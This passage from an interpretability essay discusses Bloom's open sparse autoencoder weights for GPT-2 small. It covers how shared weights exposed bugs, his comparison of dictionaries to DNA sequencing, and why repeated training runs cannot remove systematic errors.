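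There also seems to be no shared record of claims that later tests have refuted or narrowed. Someone who looks up latent 17,491 will find "cryptographic keys", but has to know Moghadasi and Ghaderi's paper to learn that ablating the latent didn't fix the failures. The same is true of attention heads. Neuronpedia now ranks GPT-2 small's heads by measures such as an induction score. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both in the top eight, but the ranking doesn't show that 5.1 needs a longer match.

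### How shared weights made errors easier to find

These obstacles would have been worse if every group had trained its own dictionaries. Because Bloom released his weights and code, other people found the ghost-gradient bug within a day and the 128-token limit soon afterwards. If he had published only a table of results, the commenter who failed to reproduce them would have had to train new autoencoders and couldn't have told whether a different result came from the training or the evaluation.

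The limit also applied to some later work. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* tested res-jb on 128-token texts, which is one reason its figures can confirm Bloom's. Its measurements at all 12 layers also show that the release has stayed usable for more than two years. Training a new version for GPT-2 small took less than four minutes on average on one consumer graphics card, so a researcher can quickly check whether a result depends on a quirk of the original dictionary.

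### Bloom's comparison with DNA sequencing

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom, a former computational biologist, compares sparse autoencoders to DNA sequencing. He writes that knowing an organism's genome doesn't cure a disease, but much of modern biology relies on databases that link genes and their products to conditions such as cancer. He hoped that access to a model's internals would similarly make some safety problems tractable.

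Biologists can't be sure a sequencer works unless it's accurate enough for them to put the DNA back into a bacterium. One of the two tests he drew from the comparison is to put a dictionary's reconstruction back into the model. By this standard, res-jb has clear flaws, but the further training in 2026 cut the added loss at layer 8 by about a third.

The other test is repetition. Biologists sequence the same DNA many times, and Bloom wanted researchers to train many autoencoders on one model and show that the results were very similar. Repetition works well for DNA because each run reads the same sequence and random errors rarely coincide. If each reading of a letter has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least two of three readings will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

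Gerasimov and colleagues have since done something close to this for GPT-2 small, pooling dictionaries from 96 training runs much as biologists build a consensus sequence from many readings. But repetition removes only errors that vary from run to run. A merged latent that the L1 penalty favours would remain, just as a mistake would if the sequencer always misread a certain letter. Finding such errors takes a method with different biases, such as ICA, or an experiment on the model that doesn't use a dictionary.

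The comparison with genes also fails because a latent's number applies only to one dictionary. Other laboratories can find a gene at its place in the genome using their own equipment. If they trained a new dictionary, any counterpart to latent 17,491 in Bloom's layer-8 dictionary would have a different number or be split among several latents.
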